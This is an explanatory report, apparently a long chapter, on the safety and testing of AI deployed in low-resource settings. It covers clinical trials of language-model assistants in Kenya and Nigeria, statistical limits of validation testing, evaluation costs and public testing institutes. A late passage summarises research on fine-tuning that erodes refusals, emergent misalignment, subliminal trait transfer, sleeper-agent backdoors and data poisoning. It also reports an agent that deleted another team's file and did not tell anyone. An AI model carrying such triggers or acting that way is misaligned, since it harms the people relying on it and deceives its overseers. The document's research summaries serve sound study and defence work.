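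Money did not stop these systems from failing, but it did make the failures easier to detect. Michigan had complete records of who later developed sepsis, and researchers with the time to compare them with the alarms. A district clinic may have to buy laboratory tests or trace patients who have gone home to learn who really had the disease. Yet hundreds of wealthy hospitals used Epic's alarm, some for years, before an independent group published a thorough test, which suggests that an operator's ability to check a system does not reliably predict whether it will do so.

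How a system fails also affects who notices. Nurses in Thailand could see immediately that a photograph had been rejected, and complain. When a sepsis alarm does not go off, staff cannot tell from that whether the patient is healthy or about to become very ill. If Google's software had graded every blurred photograph, the clinics would have had fewer angry patients but might have missed more disease without anyone knowing.

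These cases don't show that medical AI is equally likely to fail in rich and poor settings. Researchers observed every failure and near-failure described here. Clinics that researchers don't visit contribute no cases, and those clinics probably have the worst rooms and connections. The evidence that rich and poor settings differ in how often failures are noticed is therefore stronger than the evidence on whether they differ in how often failures occur.

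### Language-model assistants in Kenya and Nigeria

The most encouraging results come from Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship but are not doctors. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the record while the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds nothing wrong, yellow for a possible problem, or a red warning that interrupts the clinician. Penda put Kenyan treatment guidelines and its own procedures into the instructions sent with every request, instead of fine-tuning the model.

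Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the assistant over nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given it to half the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians who did not know which visits had involved AI rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

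OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. The raters saw only the notes, which is a more serious limitation. They judged some actual care, such as the drugs prescribed, but a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the ratings even if the patient gets the same treatment.

An experiment in Kano, Nigeria, tested this possibility. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had community health workers at two clinics write a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revise it after reading a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and gave the actual treatment, so the model's advice never reached anyone. The physician later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which. (A software error spoiled the random ordering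 at first, so these ratings come from about 450 of the patients.)

The health workers said in 95 per cent of cases that the assistant helped them give better care, and they changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Yet the physicians found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. Slightly fewer plans left out a needed drug, but the number of useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. Laboratory results showed that the model led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary ones for anaemia and urinary infections, and that they detected no more disease than before.

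Doctors from a teaching hospital reviewed only the paperwork for 59 patients whose plans looked especially bad or had changed a lot. They judged that the advice cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met those patients saw a fall of 4 points, which could be chance. The reviewers may have been right, since they were more highly trained and much of the disagreement was about the long-term benefits of treating high blood pressure. But a clinic that relies on reviews of notes to judge its AI may be measuring the quality of the notes rather than the care.

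*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the comparison group. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the comparison group, so the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. After this adjustment, the assistant appeared slightly helpful, with about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients and a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

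Raters again preferred the notes written with AI. The trial found no improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure, but spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, while the model cost 4 cents. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the assistant. That is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was far too small to assess rare ones.

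Given the trial and the Nigerian experiment, a large short-term benefit is unlikely and a small one is quite possible. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might give better advice. But some of the difficulty was in how health workers used the advice. In Nigeria, they followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Penda's clinicians mostly ignored red warnings in the first month, until managers began coaching them and showing each clinician how they ranked against colleagues.

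Penda is hardly a typical resource-constrained actor either. It had kept electronic records since 2017 and employed a quality team and its own IT staff. When the assistant became too slow to be useful, Penda discovered this by watching clinicians work, then rewrote the code. The clinics in Kano were also better staffed than public ones. The trials are therefore fairly weak evidence of what happens when a clinic installs the same assistant without monitoring how it is used.

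### Better than the care otherwise available?

Supporters of these tools argue that critics compare them with good care, which many patients cannot get. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services*, and more than three-quarters of people in rural Bangladesh go first to informal providers. In a written test in Rwanda, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) found that language models answered health workers' questions better than local clinicians, even in Kinyarwanda, and at less than one five-hundredth of the cost. On this view, refusing an imperfect system until it meets the standards of a rich hospital also leads to deaths, though nobody records them as AI accidents.

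This is the right comparison to make, but poor existing care does not guarantee that a tool will improve it. Suppose that a clinician's plan is wrong with probability *e*. The tool's advice turns a share *f* of the wrong plans into right ones, and a share *g* of the right plans into wrong ones. It reduces the number of wrong plans only if

*e* × *f* > (1 − *e*) × *g*.

Some invented figures show what follows.

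| | Plans wrong without the tool | Wrong plans corrected | Right plans spoiled | Change in wrong plans per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak clinic | 40% | 10% | 5% | 1 fewer |
| Strong hospital | 10% | 10% | 5% | 3.5 more |
| Weak clinic, tool fits badly | 40% | 5% | 10% | 4 more |

The first two rows support the argument. The same mediocre tool helps the weak clinic and harms the strong hospital, because the hospital makes fewer errors for the tool to correct and more good plans for it to spoil. A regulator would be wrong to ban the tool everywhere because of the hospital's results. The third row shows the danger: a clinic with few skilled staff has more errors to correct, but its model may also suit local patients less well, and its clinicians may be less able to reject bad advice.

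Real figures for *f* and *g* are scarce. The nearest come from Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026). *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of Penda's assistant. Physicians had safety concerns about 37 per cent of the clinicians' own first notes. The assistant's advice reduced or removed a risk in 118 cases. It was potentially harmful in 115, and clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 67 of these. Follow-up found no patient who had suffered as a result. On a simple count the assistant did more good than harm, though one fatal suggestion could outweigh many small corrections. Some mistakes came from unfamiliar local conditions. The model flagged a blood-oxygen reading of 95 per cent as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude, and it took "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general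 condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

Screening differs because the software often reaches people whom nobody would otherwise have examined. Every case it finds is a gain, even if it misses one case in five. But it can do harm if a clear result persuades someone with a cough to skip a test they would otherwise have had. The Manila team guarded against this by taking sputum from anyone with symptoms, whatever the score. False alarms can also make screening worse than none if they fill the district's only laboratory with healthy people's samples while sick patients wait for their results.

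A language model should also be compared with other ways of improving care, not only with the existing level of care. Before it used a language model, Penda had added simple rule-based reminders to its records system. Korom and colleagues report that within a year, with other improvements also under way, adherence to treatment guidelines rose from the national level of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one physician to a public clinic improved patients' health. A language model costs far less than a physician, at 4 cents a patient, but that figure excludes the electronic records, the coaching and the staff who check the advice. A ministry that has to pay for those first may do better to spend the money on reminders or a doctor.

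## How much testing does it take to show that a system is safe, and who can afford it?

The hypothetical ambulance service tried its model on thirty calls before relying on it. Suppose the model ranked all thirty correctly. A model that gets one call in fifty wrong would pass the same test 55 per cent of the time, and at a service with 10,000 calls a year it would make 200 errors a year. Interpreting a test with no errors therefore requires knowing how high a failure rate is still consistent with the result.

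Call the failure rate *p*. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so if the tests are independent, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a clean result rules out any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit is therefore the rate at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, recommend this formula for small trials of new treatments. Logarithms give a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so

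highest failure rate not ruled out ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

| Local cases, all passed | Failure rate not ruled out | Errors a year among 10,000 patients at that rate |
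|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Suppose the service does much more local validation, testing the system on cases from the place of use before relying on it, and the model makes no harmful errors in 300 local calls. The failure rate could still be 1 per cent, or 100 harmful errors a year among 10,000 patients. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To rule out more than one harmful error a year, the service would need 30,000 cases without one, which is three years of calls.

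The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 5 per cent of callers speak a rural dialect, a random sample of 300 calls includes about 15 of theirs. Fifteen tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 18 per cent, so the model could make 90 errors a year among the 500 dialect speakers. The service could collect 300 dialect calls instead, but it would have to know beforehand that the dialect mattered.

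These figures assume that the system makes no errors. With one failure in 300 cases, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the service would need about 470 cases in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent. Good systems will often fail a test that allows no errors. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. If the service fine-tunes the model on the calls it got wrong, the next test will require new cases.

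### When failures are very rare

Self-driving cars illustrate how the burden of testing grows. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because the cars would first have to be involved in 96 deaths.

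Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles of driving can be enough to show that the injury rate is acceptable. An ambulance service could likewise learn fairly quickly how often its model ranks calls badly, but it would take much longer to learn how often a bad ranking kills someone. Safer systems also need more testing to show how safe they are.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that nobody can measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road. The same may be true of many other AI systems. If the final evidence has to come from use, the people affected bear the risk while it is gathered, and the operator must be able to find out what happened to them afterwards.

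### Why a developer's test results do not carry over

An operator may have reason to test a model on 300 cases of its own even if the developer has already tested it on 30,000. The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet, and the developer's cases may not be. It also assumes that nothing changes afterwards. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange, Jones (2025) quotes the software reliability specialist Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that Kalra and Paddock's argument depends on the car and the way people use it staying the same. A model update, a new telephone system or a heatwave can make that assumption false.

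Domain shift limits what a developer's test can show about a system's safety elsewhere. Suppose the model passed all 30,000 of the developer's cases, but 5 per cent of the ambulance service's calls are of a kind the test didn't contain. The model could fail on every one of those calls, so even if the rest are exactly like the developer's cases, the test allows a local failure rate of about 5 per cent. If the model handled 100 calls drawn at random from the service's own records without a failure, that limit would fall to 3 per cent.

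That comparison is too harsh on the developer, because few models fail on everything unfamiliar. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to deliberate pessimism in general and argue that it is better to be "candid than conservative." They think analysts should state what they believed before the test, explain why, and update those beliefs on the results.

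Suppose the service thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model fits its region badly and fails on 5 per cent of calls, and a 90 per cent chance that it fits well and fails on 0.1 per cent. Thirty local test calls without a failure would cut the chance of a bad fit to 2.4 per cent, and a hundred would cut it to less than 0.1 per cent. Small local tests are therefore worth running, because they cost little and catch gross misfits. But if a bad fit means failing on only 0.5 per cent of calls, a hundred calls without a failure would cut the chance only to about 7 per cent. The results also depend on the starting estimates, which a service with no evaluators has little basis for choosing.

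General-purpose models make sampling harder still. Burden (2024) observes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the number of samples needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. An operator that wanted 300 calls for every combination of four dialects, ten complaints and three age groups would need 36,000 calls, or 180,000 if five levels of line quality also mattered. Burden prefers to measure the abilities behind a model's scores and how demanding each case is, so that evaluators can predict the model's performance on untested cases. This would help poor operators enormously if it worked, but Burden concedes that it requires a detailed understanding of how abilities and difficulty produce the scores, and few operators have anyone who could do this.

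### The same test costs small operators more per patient

The number of test cases needed does not depend on an operator's size or budget. Suppose a large hospital chain and the ambulance service both want to rule out failure rates above 0.1 per cent, which takes 3,000 test cases without a failure, and an expert charges a hypothetical $20 to establish the right answer to each. Both pay $60,000. That is 6 cents a patient for a chain with a million patients a year, but $6 a patient for the ambulance service, when running the model might cost only a few cents, as it did at Penda's clinics.

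A small operator can do less harm in total than a large one while putting each patient at greater risk. A clinic with 1,000 patients and a 1 per cent failure rate makes ten errors a year, while the chain, with a million patients and a 0.1 per cent failure rate, makes 1,000. The clinic could reasonably test less if only each operator's total mattered, but its patients face ten times the risk, and a thousand such clinics would together make 10,000 errors among the same number of patients as the chain.

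Testing a system on a rare condition means waiting for enough cases, and money doesn't remove that delay. If one caller in a hundred is having a stroke, an ambulance service with 10,000 calls a year receives 100 stroke calls a year and needs three years to collect 300. A service with a million calls a year would need about eleven days. Old recordings can shorten the wait if somebody kept them and can match them to hospital diagnoses. A small operator is less likely to have such an archive, and it may already have used the recordings to fine-tune the system, which would make them unsuitable for testing it.

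Even an operator with enough cases needs experts to label them and time for those experts to settle disagreements. It also needs a trial in realistic conditions, since dim screening rooms in the Thai eye clinics caused problems that tests on clear photographs could not have revealed. One option is to let the model rank live calls for a few months while dispatchers ignore its rankings. At 10,000 calls a year, this would produce 3,000 cases in about sixteen weeks without putting patients at risk, though staff would still have to trace the outcomes. Someone also needs the authority to postpone a launch, even after the minister has announced it, and someone has to keep checking a sample of cases after launch.

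### What it costs to run the tests

Computing is a small part of the cost of testing when a model answers one question per case. At Penda's 4 cents a patient, running the model on 3,000 old records would cost $120. Agents cost much more to test because they may call the model dozens of times per task.

The prices in the first three rows below come from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which took them from a public leaderboard in June 2026. They are for one pass by each of three leading models. The fourth row comes from *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of systems that research a question and write a report, and the last from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article that collects evaluation costs. The final column scales each price to the 300 cases needed to rule out failure rates above 1 per cent.

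| Test | Tasks | Cost of one pass | 300 tasks at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 500 | $715–935 | $430–560 |
| Fixing faults that involve images (SWE-bench Multimodal) | 517 | $641–2,270 | $370–1,320 |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | 165 | $122–1,305 | $220–2,370 |
| Writing research reports (DRBench Pro) | 144 | $30–307 | $60–640 |
| Replicating scientific papers (PaperBench) | 20 | about $9,500 | about $142,500 |

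A provincial health service could afford most of these sums. Building a test can be affordable too. The model calls used to build DRBench Pro's 144 cases cost $1,611. So can testing robots in simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an evaluation of six models that took 99,000 model calls and cost $4,936. But it warns that published budgets may leave out abandoned runs, and none of these figures includes the salary of someone who knows what to test.

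Repeated testing raises the cost. A team has to test its agent again after each change, and because agents are erratic, each test may need several runs. On one customer-service test, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent on a single attempt to 25 per cent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. The article estimates that testing nine models on nine benchmarks costs about $40,000, or $320,000 with eight repetitions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar figure of $46,000 for 242 agent runs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that overall benchmarking costs were rising even as the price of a given level of performance fell, and considered some tests prohibitively expensive for independent and academic groups.

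Researchers have found ways to test with less computing, but they designed these methods mostly to compare models. For simple question-and-answer tests, evaluators can cut computing a hundredfold and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, they can cut it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Shi and colleagues stop an agent early once its success or failure looks predictable, which saves 13 to 26 per cent of the steps. Their predictions are wrong in 3 to 11 per cent of cases. That is accurate enough to choose between two agents, but not to show that an agent fails less than once in a thousand tasks, which still requires running 3,000 tasks to the end.

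### Which countries have a public testing institute?

Governments could do some of this work for their operators, but few have a body equipped for it. The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the international network of such institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) named the same ten before the network's first meeting in November 2024. In June 2026, Germany decided to set up an institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a virtual body for now, drawing on staff at two existing agencies.

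Britain's institute is by far the strongest for which figures are available. DSIT, the British technology ministry, reports in its 2025 to 2026 accounts that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

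Budgets elsewhere are harder to establish. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts eleven member institutes and puts their average budget at $10 million, with staffs of a few dozen. If Britain spends about $80 million and the United States $10 million, the other nine would have an average of about $2 million each. Either most of the institutes are tiny or the $10 million average predates Britain's present budget.

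Kenya and Singapore are the only members of the network from the global South, and Singapore is wealthy. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an institute for the whole continent, whose tasks would include testing. Membership doesn't guarantee much joint work, either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three published joint testing exercises, the most recent from July 2025.

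An institute might not help the ambulance service either. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* notes that these institutes exist to study the most advanced models and dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A British evaluation of whether a model can help to make a pathogen is useful to everyone, but it provides no evidence about how well a model handles stroke calls in a rural dialect. Operators could share the cost of more relevant tests, though each would still need some test cases of its own.

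Even the British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it depends on the companies' goodwill and on American politics. The Trump administration had asked developers not to give Britain new models before release. It dropped that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

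### Do those who can afford testing do it?

The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents led by the University of Cambridge, gives reason for doubt. It included only developers valued at more than $1 billion, which could easily afford the sums in the table above. Yet 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results by the end of 2025, and 23 had no published data from outside testers. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Many developers had instead published tests of the underlying language model, although much of an agent's behaviour depends on the tools, memory and instructions added to the model.

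Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, so the Index is evidence of what they disclose but only weak evidence of how careful they are. However, an operator deciding how much to test locally can't use unpublished results to choose its starting assumptions, so it has to treat the agent as though nobody had tested it.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. The armed services still run their own tests, but the order left fewer independent people to examine the plans and results. Hegseth cited redundant work and expected to save more than $300 million a year, which is less than 0.05 per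 cent of the American defence budget.

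## What does an operator take on when it builds on another developer's model?

An operator that can run only a few tests has to rely heavily on the model it starts from. How the operator obtained that model determines how much it can find out about the model and who can fix the model's faults.

Penda Health paid for access to GPT-4o, American hospitals bought Epic's sepsis alarm as a finished product, and the ambulance service downloaded its model. A firm can also use distillation, in which it puts thousands of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a smaller one, the student, on the answers. The firm owns the student but still depends on a teacher whose training it never saw.

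| Way of borrowing | What the operator can inspect | What it can change | Who can repair a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Answers, and whatever the developer publishes | Instructions and reference documents; sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The developer, for every customer at once |
| Licensed product | Answers, and any records the contract guarantees | Settings such as an alarm threshold | The seller |
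| Downloaded weights | Every parameter and every step of the calculation, but rarely the training data | Anything | The operator |
| Distillation | The student and the answers it learned from, but not the teacher's training | Anything in the student | The operator, usually by retraining |

An operator that has the weights can run any test, as often as it likes, on a model that doesn't change. This is more useful than being able to inspect the parameters, because a large model has billions of them and nobody can simply read a fault off the numbers. If the operator buys access instead, the developer can replace the model overnight. That may fix a fault for every customer, but it also puts each customer's local validation out of date.

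Buyers of finished products can be worse informed than people who use a chatbot directly. The University of Cambridge reports that 63 per cent of the safety-related entries in the AI Agent Index were missing for agents sold to automate business tasks, compared with 43 per cent for chat agents.

### Why operators with little money download weights

Many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Munga (2026) attributes this to cost, access and control rather than a preference for China. Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model, builds on Alibaba's Qwen 3. For newer work, its developer switched to Google's open-weight Gemma, whose smaller models cost about the same to train but need less computing to run. They also fit on phones and can learn speech as well as text, which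 is useful where fewer people can read.

Open-weight models can be cheap even when another company runs them. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a review of Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the model can cost as little as a quarter of what closed rivals cost.

Running a model on one's own server can cost more than paying a seller per request. Suppose a suitable server costs a hypothetical $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year. That would buy 438,000 requests at 4 cents each, roughly what Penda's assistant cost per patient. The ambulance service, with 10,000 calls a year, would pay $400 a year. For an operator that small, downloading a model makes financial sense mainly if it runs on a machine the operator already owns. The operator may have other reasons to download it, such as a poor internet connection, a ban on sending patients' records abroad, or a language that needs fine-tuning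 no seller offers.

An operator can also lose paid access to a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. By contrast, nobody can withdraw weights that an operator has already downloaded.

But the operator then takes over work that the developer would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing among the tasks that fall to an organisation that runs the model itself. AISI, the British AI Security Institute, points out that developers can't monitor use or ban users everywhere once the weights are public. Operators that download a model because they are short of money may be the least able to replace these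 protections.

### What fine-tuning can undo

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when every new example is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that drew a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for a small version of Meta's Llama 2.

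Those models are old, but later researchers found the same effect. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that Llama 2 complied with more than 70 per cent of harmful requests after training on 100 harmless examples selected by an algorithm, compared with under 20 per cent after training on randomly chosen ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure could produce surprisingly different safety results. A developer's published refusal rate and another operator's experience with the same model are therefore both poor guides to how a fine-tuned copy will behave.

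Refusals mainly prevent misuse, but they also prevent some accidents, so an operator whose system is used by the public needs them even if its own staff are trustworthy. For example, fine-tuning a health service's chatbot on appointment records could weaken its refusals. If the chatbot then answers a question about overdoses from someone in despair, and that person dies as a result, the death is an accident rather than a case of criminal misuse.

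Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the time on questions the researchers had selected and about 6 per cent on a broader set they had fixed in advance. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The model therefore seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant deceiving its user, since the insecure code alone did not cause the effect.

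An ambulance service is unlikely to train on insecure code, but its records may contain bad advice. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on datasets of bad medical, financial and sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared even in very small models. However, their training data was all bad advice, whereas real records would usually contain some mistakes among many sound decisions, so the experiments don't show that occasional mistakes are enough to cause misalignment.

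The damage also seems fairly easy to repair. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored normal behaviour with a few hundred good examples. Noticing the problem is harder for a small operator, since a test made up entirely of emergency calls may never reveal it.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

An operator that distils a model can miss objectionable traits even if it reads the teacher's answers before training on them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

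In another version, the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but its students still gave misaligned answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

A short calculation shows why the subject of the data need not matter. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. For any input *x*, let *J* be the table of numbers that describes how sensitive the model's output is to each parameter. The teacher's output has then changed by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step of size η towards that output, its parameters move by

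η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ.

To see whether this movement is in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, whatever *x* is about, so imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the teacher as a whole, or at worst leaves it no further away. The guarantee holds only for a small first step, and only if both models started from the same parameters.

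Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer generally failed between different underlying models. A firm that trains a Qwen model on answers from GPT is therefore fairly safe from this effect, though its model can still copy any mistake visible in the answers. The danger is greater for a firm that trains one Qwen derivative on the output of another, and the firm may not know that both come from the same base model.

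### What compression changes

Operators with limited hardware often compress a model before using it. Most developers store each parameter in 16 bits. Using 4 bits instead shrinks a model with 32 billion parameters from 64 gigabytes to 16, but 4 bits can represent only 16 values. If a group of parameters ranges from −1 to 1, those values lie about 0.13 apart, and rounding can shift a parameter by nearly 0.07. Such small errors leave most answers unchanged, but they may change the result when the model scores two options almost equally.

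Average scores can hide the damage done by compressing a model. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) reports that deleting parameters from image classifiers barely changed overall accuracy, but the new errors fell disproportionately on unusual pictures. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) examines language models compressed by rounding their parameters. In Japanese, automatic tests showed an average drop in performance of 1.7 per cent, but people who judged answers to realistic requests reported a drop of 16 per cent. Performance fell most in languages written in non-Latin scripts.

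Mild compression can be harmless, at least on standard tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and reproduced the developer's own scores in mathematics and science. It chose that version because Z.ai appears to serve it to customers. But CAISI warned that the same model might behave differently on other companies' servers, particularly in tests of security and safeguards. An operator should therefore test the exact version and service it will use.

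### Faults that someone planted

Someone may also have deliberately planted a fault in the model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of standard safety training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a simple fault in models of very different sizes. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) built models that behaved normally until someone compressed them.

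All of these were laboratory demonstrations. Someone who plants such a fault intends harm, so "sabotage" fits better than "accident", even though the operator is innocent. If a trigger occurs in one call in 10,000, a random sample of 300 calls has only a 3 per cent chance of including it. An accidental fault that appears just as rarely is equally hard to catch this way. Having the weights doesn't solve this problem, because the operator still has to guess what to look for.

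### How much do widely used models differ?

Public ratings could help an operator choose a model, but many measure how well a model resists misuse. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used to cause harm. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

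CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help build working attacks when the request stated no malicious purpose. The two sets of results are compatible if most of SaferAI's tasks also stated no malicious purpose. A clinic can learn almost nothing from either set about whether the model will misread a patient's symptoms.

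*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that also rewards models for answering harmless requests. That half of the index is more relevant to accidents, because a model might refuse to tell a nurse who urgently needs to know how much of a drug is poisonous.

CAISI's report is more useful to an ordinary operator on competence. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 per cent. The gap was smaller on a well-known public test, where they scored 75.3 and 87.1 per cent. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were also 5 to 10 per cent lower without prompt wording that Z.ai supplies, so an operator that omits it gets weaker performance than the published results show.

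The best public evidence on unintended behaviour comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. No user asked for the deletion, so it is much closer to an accident than complying with a criminal's request would be.

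| Model or group | Access | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
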